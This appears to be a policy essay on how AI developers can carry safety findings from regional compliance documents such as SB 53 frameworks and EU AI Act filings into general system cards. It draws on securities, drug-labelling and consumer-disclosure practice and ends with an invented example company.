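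Promises that are expensive to keep can make a company say less, even when no law enforces them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) describes this problem in earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. If a model reached a higher capability threshold, Anthropic would have to add very expensive safeguards or pause, which gave it an incentive not to declare that the model had reached the threshold. Anthropic gave this as one reason for rewriting the policy in February 2026. Its main reason was that it might fall behind less careful companies if it alone kept certain promises. Anthropic didn't cite liability, but fines would presumably strengthen such an incentive.

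A forced merger would also put at risk the public roadmap of safety goals that the rewritten policy requires. Anthropic describes these goals as "ambitious, yet achievable" rather than as hard commitments, and publicly grades its own progress towards them. If the roadmap were part of its SB 53 framework, a cautious lawyer would want to remove any goal the company might miss. Labelling the goals as non-binding might solve this, but a developer can't be sure that a court would respect the label, because the statute requires developers to comply with their frameworks.

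This freedom has a drawback for readers, because a company can weaken a voluntary policy more easily. In the same rewrite, Anthropic dropped language implying that it would pause development if it couldn't keep risks acceptable. SB 53's duty to justify material changes probably didn't apply, since Anthropic had named a different document as its compliance framework two months earlier, but Anthropic explained the change anyway. Williams and Freund fear that other companies will use the change as an excuse to lower their own commitments without adding the transparency measures Anthropic introduced.

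Separation also gives a company less protection than it might expect. SB 53's ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk covers system cards, blog posts and voluntary policies, and other laws aren't limited to catastrophic risk. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened the November lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in, the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI misled the public with assurances about how well it monitored its models and secured its test environments. The state is suing under California's unfair-competition and nuisance laws, which can apply whether or not an assurance appeared in a compliance framework.

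The liability argument therefore holds for promises but is weak for findings. Moving a promise into a binding framework makes it riskier, because the developer might fail to keep it. Copying a true test finding into the system card adds little risk, and a false, material one can cause legal trouble in any document.

Forcing Anthropic to put its voluntary roadmap into the compliance framework would create new legal duties and could lead it to disclose less, but repeating a finding from the framework in the system card would create no new duty under the framework. A developer can divide its commitments between two policies and still give every reader the same facts, so the liability argument doesn't justify leaving a finding only in the compliance framework. The copy's wording could drift from the original until one of them misleads readers, but copying word for word and dating both versions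 should prevent most of that.

### How other industries carry disclosures across borders

Brackin compares universal disclosure to US rules on securities, loan terms and food labels, which give people the same information in every state. These comparisons support the principle, but a national government can impose such rules across its country, while no authority can impose them on AI documents worldwide. Company reporting and medicines are closer parallels because information in both fields has to cross from one legal system into another.

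A foreign company with shares listed in New York generally must use Form 6-K to give the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) any material information that it makes public under its home country's law, files with a stock exchange that publishes it, or sends to its shareholders. If a Japanese manufacturer tells the Tokyo exchange about a serious factory fire, for example, American investors should soon be able to read about it in the SEC's public database. The United States doesn't need its own rule about factory fires because it relies on the foreign disclosure and requires a copy.

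Ohio or Kenya could use the Form 6-K method for AI. A short law could require any developer selling a model there to deposit whatever safety documents it publishes under another jurisdiction's law. Officials and customers would then have one place to look, and wouldn't need to know that SB 53 exists. But Form 6-K depends on information being public, or having to be public, somewhere else, so a similar AI rule would cover OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework but not a Model Report sent only to the AI Office.

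Form 6-K also offers a way to limit the chilling effect of liability. Companies "furnish" the form rather than "file" it, so investors can't sue under a provision that covers misleading statements in filed documents, though the general rules against securities fraud still apply. A legislature worried that SB 53 discourages ambitious statements could make a similar distinction, imposing full liability for a framework's commitments but liability only for dishonesty in sections marked as goals.

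Drug makers, by contrast, keep a *company core data sheet* for a medicine they sell in many countries. This internal document sets out the company's position on the drug's uses, doses and risks. Part of it lists the safety information that the company wants on the label in every country where it sells the drug, unless a national authority requires a change. Staff preparing a label for Brazil or Canada start from this text and explain any changes they make.

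National drug labels still differ because each authority makes its own decisions at its own pace. In April 2016, the US Food and Drug Administration eased the limits on prescribing metformin, a common diabetes drug, to people with reduced kidney function. The European Medicines Agency recommended a similar change that October. Between those dates, US and European doctors could have been working from different official advice about the same drug. One drug doesn't show how large the differences are overall, but it shows that a shared internal text can't keep public labels identical.

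AI developers could adapt the drug industry's core data sheet by keeping one master list of findings and drawing on it for every system card, framework and regulatory filing. No authority has to approve the wording of a system card before release, so developers have less excuse than drug makers for differences between documents. Developers could also improve on the drug makers' practice by publishing most of the list, since patients normally see only the national label.

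### What counts as prominent enough

Two existing standards for consumer and privacy information help decide where in the general text a finding should go, though neither is about AI risk.

The US Federal Trade Commission expects disclosures needed to keep consumers from being misled to be "clear and conspicuous", which its guidance explains as hard to miss and easy for ordinary people to understand. The agency advises advertisers to place a qualification close to the claim it qualifies, and not to leave essential information behind a vaguely labelled link. If a developer writes in its system card that it tests for "all major risks", but admits only in a European document that it has no test for manipulation, the admission is in the wrong place because someone who reads the claim won't see it.

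The standard would matter less if the developer made no general claim, because the disclosure would have nothing to correct. Brackin suggests that the FTC could use it against siloed disclosure in privacy policies, but as of January 2026 knew of no regulator that had directly addressed the question. A California court could look to the FTC's interpretation when applying SB 53's similar phrase, though the statute does not require it to.

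According to Brackin, the EU's guidelines on transparency under the GDPR (WP260) recommend that the first layer of a layered privacy notice cover the processing that most affects people and any "processing which could surprise them". People also shouldn't have to hunt for the information. The guidelines don't mention regional sections, and they don't bind anyone writing about a model's ability to help build weapons.

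Surprise is a good test of what belongs in a system card's executive summary. A developer could give the summary to a colleague who hasn't seen the compliance framework, then show her the framework, ask what she hadn't expected, and add those points to the summary.

### A decision procedure

A developer can take each disclosure in its regional documents through these steps:

1. Rewrite it as a plain sentence, without the statute's terms. Separate any facts, promises and procedures that the original combines.
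2. Leave procedures in the regional document.
3. For each fact, ask the engineers whether it is true of the model in other regions. If it is, put it in a general document. If it is true only in some places, put it there anyway and name the places.
4. Leave each promise in the document where the company made it. If outsiders might rely on it, describe it in a general document, including whom it covers and whether a law enforces it.
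5. If security or the law prevents publication of a detail, publish the rest and state what kind of information is missing. Consider sending the detail to other regulators who can protect it.
6. Put anything that would surprise a reader of the general document in the executive summary. Put the rest under a heading that names the subject, not the law.
7. Use the same wording in both documents, and check each copy whenever the other changes.

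Some items need only a short summary and a link. A European summary of training data may list thousands of web domains, too many to be useful in a system card. The card could instead state the main facts and link to the full list with the words "the websites we took the most training data from". A novelist in Ohio would learn more from that wording than from "EU AI Act documentation".

Step 4 is likely to cause the most argument inside a company, because lawyers may fear that telling a wider audience about a promise will extend the promise to that audience. The description should therefore state the limit as plainly as the promise. A customer may be disappointed to learn that a commitment covers only European models, but that is better than if she relied on a commitment the company never made to her.

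### An invented example

The company, model and test results below are invented. Larkfield sells a model called Lark 2 in Europe and the United States.

| Document | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| System card | "Larkfield tests its models for a range of societal risks and is improving its methods." | In the executive summary, under "Influence campaigns": "Lark 2 completed 14 of 20 simulated campaigns to manipulate public opinion without human help. We ran the tests in English and used AI models to play the public, so we don't know how well Lark 2 would persuade real people. We have not estimated how likely or how severe the harm would be. We sell the same model, with the same safeguards, everywhere we operate. We have promised the European AI Office that we will reassess this risk every six months, but we have not promised to publish the results." |
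| Compliance framework, under "EU AI Act disclosures" | "Lark 2 completed 14 of 20 simulated influence campaigns without human help. Larkfield has not estimated the severity or probability of harm. It will reassess this risk every six months." | The same paragraph as in the system card, followed by the name of the Larkfield company responsible for EU compliance and its contact details for regulators. |

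The old system card fails the equivalence test because a reader couldn't learn from it that Larkfield had tested for manipulation or that the model did well. The new text is 76 words longer and adds the limits of the manipulation test, since "14 of 20" alone could make Lark 2 seem better at persuading people than the evidence supports.

Larkfield's lawyers should have few concerns about most of the paragraph, which reports existing facts and describes a promise the company has already made. They should check the sentence about selling the same model with the same safeguards everywhere most carefully. If an engineer later turns on a stricter filter only for European users, that sentence becomes false in every country.
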